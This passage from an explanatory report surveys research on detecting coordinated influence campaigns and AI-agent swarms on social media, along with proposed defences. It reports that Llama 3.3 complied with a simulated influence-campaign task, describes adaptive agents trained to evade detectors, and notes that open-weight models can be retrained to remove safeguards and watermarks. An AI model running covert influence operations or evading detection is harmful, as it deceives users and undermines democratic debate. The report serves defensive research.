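Keeping only the strongest connections between accounts, as earlier researchers had done, worked little better than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Co-retweets scored 0.55 this way and text similarity 0.47. Luceri and colleagues did much better by looking for accounts that resembled many others, even weakly, instead of pairs that resembled each other strongly. They also combined five signals: shared posts, shared web links, identical sequences of hashtags, very fast re-shares and similar text. This raised the average AUC to 0.83.

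Combining signals helped because campaigns differ. The co-retweet network contained 94% of the Cuban campaign's accounts but only 58% of the Chinese campaign's. The combined network contained at least 84% of each country's campaign accounts.

The researchers then trained a classifier on labelled accounts. Its average precision was 0.96, meaning that 96 of every 100 accounts it flagged belonged to a campaign. When they combined all six countries, precision was 0.95 and recall, the share of campaign accounts it caught, was 0.70.

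These figures may overstate how well the method works. The Chinese campaign accounts had posted about 2,700 tweets each, while the researchers collected at most 100 from each ordinary user, and an average of 46 per user in the Chinese comparison group. A sample of 46 tweets offers few opportunities to find similarities with other accounts.

Precision also depends on how common campaign accounts are. They made up about 6% of the accounts in this dataset. Suppose a platform runs a detector on a million accounts, and it catches 70% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 0.2% of ordinary users.

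| Share of accounts that are operators | Operators caught | Ordinary users flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the USC simulation | 140,000 | 1,600 | 99% |
| 6% | 42,000 | 1,880 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 700 | 1,998 | 26% |

A detector whose flags are nearly always right when bots are common can be mostly wrong when bots are rare, even if its error rates stay the same. An innocent person can lose an account over a mistaken flag, so researchers usually choose cautious settings and check the results by hand. *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (Lee, 2024) describes how a USC team did this on X. The team searched 17.8 million tweets for accounts that shared the same links, reviewed the clusters manually and identified 34 coordinated accounts. Fifteen of them had the same sentence in their profiles. The researchers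 thought they had probably found only a small part of the coordinated activity.

Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, applied a similar method to 793,000 TikTok videos about the same election. They found suspicious clusters by looking for synchronised posting and repeated hashtag sequences, but not by comparing video transcripts. Some of the clusters used AI-generated voiceovers. They couldn't calculate how often the method was right because they had no list of confirmed campaign accounts to check against.

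A single account's habits can also help identify it as part of a campaign. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) looked for 99 Russian troll accounts among 12,064 Reddit users. They scored classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A classifier that used only the sequence of each account's actions scored 0.95, and one that used the text of its posts scored 0.91. Given only an account's first three actions, the classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.74 respectively. The trolls tended to start several new threads at once, while ordinary newcomers more often replied to existing ones. People ran those accounts between 2015 and 2018, and AI agents may have different habits.

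### Unfamiliar campaigns and AI-written posts

Detectors learn from campaigns already exposed and do worse on new ones. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, measured the drop on 20 Twitter campaigns. Half the accounts in their tests were operators, so guessing would give an F1 of about 0.5.

| Detector | F1 on states it had trained on | F1 on states it had not |
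|---|---|---|
| Text of the posts | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Combined network of Luceri and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| IOHunter, which uses networks and text | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Tian and Rizoiu's detector, ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| The same detector, trained against adaptive agents | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The text detector was almost useless on an unfamiliar state's campaign, while the two detectors that used networks held up better. This supports the USC team's advice to look at how accounts behave together, although even the combined network's score fell by a fifth.

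Tian and Rizoiu trained the detector in the last row against software agents that imitated real campaign accounts, retraining it as the agents adapted to it. Against such agents, the final detector missed 15% of operators and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary accounts, compared with 43% and 12% after ordinary training. The improvement is large, but a platform could not automatically suspend accounts using a detector that wrongly flags one in ten ordinary users.

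The agents that Tian and Rizoiu rewarded for engagement mostly became easier to detect, because they learned the rapid, emotional re-sharing that older campaigns were known for. An operator who wants a large audience may therefore have to accept a higher risk of detection.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) is the closest test of whether detectors can find campaigns written by language models. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 real Telegram channels and added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, so they knew which channels a detector should flag. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked only on campaigns with that pattern. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It ranked the channels of every high-volume campaign above nearly all ordinary ones, even when half of a campaign's channels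 wrote in Russian and half in English. It failed on low-volume campaigns, where the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious included at most one from the campaign.

A search for copied text misses posts with varied wording, but a search for repeated ideas may still catch them. However, the researchers set these campaigns' schedules themselves and used the model only to write. No published test appears to have run a detector on a self-directed team of AI agents among real users.

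Evidence from a live platform is less encouraging for tools that judge accounts one at a time. In Stuff, Menczer says his group's detector, Botometer, could not tell the fox8 network's AI-driven accounts from human ones. AI models trained to recognise AI-generated text also failed.

People are not very good at spotting bots on their own. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment on a test platform with 80 bots that had learned to adapt to a bot detector. La Gatta also worked on the USC study. Of the 225 people who signed up, 86 took an active part. The F1 score for identifying bots was 0.45 for men and 0.44 for women, a difference well within chance. Combining participants' reports with AI detectors' predictions worked better than using either alone. Participants had been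 asked to look for bots and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so people scrolling through an ordinary feed would probably notice fewer.

### Activists who look like bots

In the example above, A and B could just as easily be two volunteers who follow the same campaign office. Members of a movement share the same links, use the same hashtags and post at the same time because they have agreed to or are reacting to the same news, so their co-retweet score is high even though they aren't deceiving anyone.

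*The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) describes a community so highly coordinated that earlier methods would have labelled it malicious, but its members were protesting activists. Another community had the second-lowest coordination in the data and would have escaped suspicion. Its accounts that coordinated more also spread more propaganda, which the researchers took as evidence of malicious intent.

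Coordination does not always involve deception. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have become good at detecting coordination but have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. News events make this harder. Some of the false alarms in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) came when many people responded to the same real-world event.

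The USC results can't show how a detector would cope with this, because the simulation had no group of genuine enthusiasts for comparison.

Detectors may also wrongly flag some political groups more often than others, so platforms that act on those flags could silence some groups far more than others. When set to catch 80% of the channels in one low-volume Telegram campaign, Antonakaki and Ioannidis's meaning-based detector wrongly flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels. It flagged 27% of the ordinary channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and other Arab ones, and none of the Israeli ones. The exact rates are uncertain because some groups were small, with only eight Israeli channels. The likely cause of the difference is that some communities relay the same few sources, so their posts are alike even without secret coordination.

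### The defences proposed in *Science*

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published on 22 January 2026, offers the most detailed proposals. Its 22 authors include Menczer and Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the letter-game experiments. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying their tone and content, adapt to responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The USC bots had identities, memories and a shared aim, but they only partly meet this definition because their posts were very similar and they had only one platform.

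Schroeder and colleagues don't expect any defence to be foolproof. They want to make manipulation more expensive and discovery more likely.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous detection with public audits | Platforms and regulators | Swarms may learn to resemble real movements, and governments could misuse the rules |
| "AI shields" that label or hide suspect posts | Platforms and their users | Swarms could file false reports against opponents |
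| Stronger proof that a person is behind an account | Platforms and governments | Many people have no identity documents, and dissidents need anonymity |
| Openly labelled AI counter-messages | Governments or platforms, under independent oversight | A government could use them against its critics |
| An "AI Influence Observatory" that publishes verified incidents | Universities, charities and international bodies | It needs data from others |
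| No revenue from fake engagement | Platforms | Platforms and politicians may resist |

Most of these proposals target fake identities and hidden coordination, so they don't require anyone to judge whether a post is true. This makes them suited to influence campaigns that make no false claims. But Schroeder and colleagues present no measurements of how well any of the proposals would work. Continuous detection also requires distinguishing a swarm from a burst of genuine activism, which they acknowledge is difficult.

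They also recommend using simulated swarms to test detectors, and argue that simulation may be the only reliable way to see how such systems behave. But when Antonakaki and Ioannidis moved their campaigns from real Telegram data into a full simulation, every detector failed or nearly failed. All the simulated channels ran on one model and, on the meaning-based measure, were about 40 times as alike as the real ones, so the campaigns no longer stood out. Tian and Rizoiu had better results when they combined simulated operators with real ordinary users, and their detector got better at identifying real campaigns it had never seen. It therefore seems sensible to simulate the attackers but use real data for ordinary users.

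### Access to data

Researchers outside the platforms need data on who shared what and when, but they have lost much of their access to it. Menczer says X ended free academic access to its data after Elon Musk took over, and that the US government has since dismantled programmes against foreign influence campaigns and cut research funding. The labelled Twitter campaigns in the tests above all date from early 2021 or before, so the detectors were trained on operations that predate ChatGPT.

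Access to one platform wouldn't be enough to detect a campaign. Olejnik and colleagues point out that the evidence may lie in how a story moves between sites, and may become clear only after the campaign is over. Schroeder and colleagues want governments to encourage platforms to give independent researchers access that protects users' privacy. They also want governments to require prompt disclosure when a platform flags an account as part of a coordinated campaign.

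### Models that refuse

AI companies could stop some influence campaigns before they post anything by training models to refuse the work. The USC team didn't disguise the task it gave Llama 3.3, so the model could have refused, but it complied. Refusals can also be too broad. A model that always declined to praise a candidate couldn't help legitimate political campaigns promote theirs.

Refusals work best when the company runs the model on its own computers, where it can also close a customer's account. Menczer warns that people can retrain open-weight models to remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the altered copies. The groups that reportedly ran AI agents on live platforms in 2026 used open-weight models. Menczer also wants AI companies to add watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, but someone who controls a downloaded model doesn't have to keep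 them.

This leaves platforms as the main defence, because they can examine the account that published a post, whichever model wrote it.

### What platforms stand to lose

Luceri told Ballon that aggressive bot detection could reduce a platform's active user base, which may discourage companies that make money by keeping people on their pages. Schroeder and colleagues similarly argue that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures behind platforms' revenue, and that users who can't recognise sophisticated bots can't punish a platform by leaving it. People may still leave if bots overwhelm their feeds. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to keep manipulation at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it.

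The record on enforcement is mixed. X had suspended eight of the 34 accounts in the 2024 election study when USC announced the study, and TikTok had removed only a small fraction of those that Luceri and colleagues considered suspicious. The platforms may have removed so few because they were reluctant to lose users, or because private information, such as login records, showed that some of the accounts belonged to real partisans. Meta and X did remove some networks in 2026.

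Ballon's announcement includes no response from any platform, and none appears to have responded publicly to the USC study. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms publish audited figures for bot traffic, and suggest that advertisers and app stores could drop platforms that don't comply with detection rules. A platform could then lose advertising if it kept its bots, although removing them would reduce its apparent number of users.
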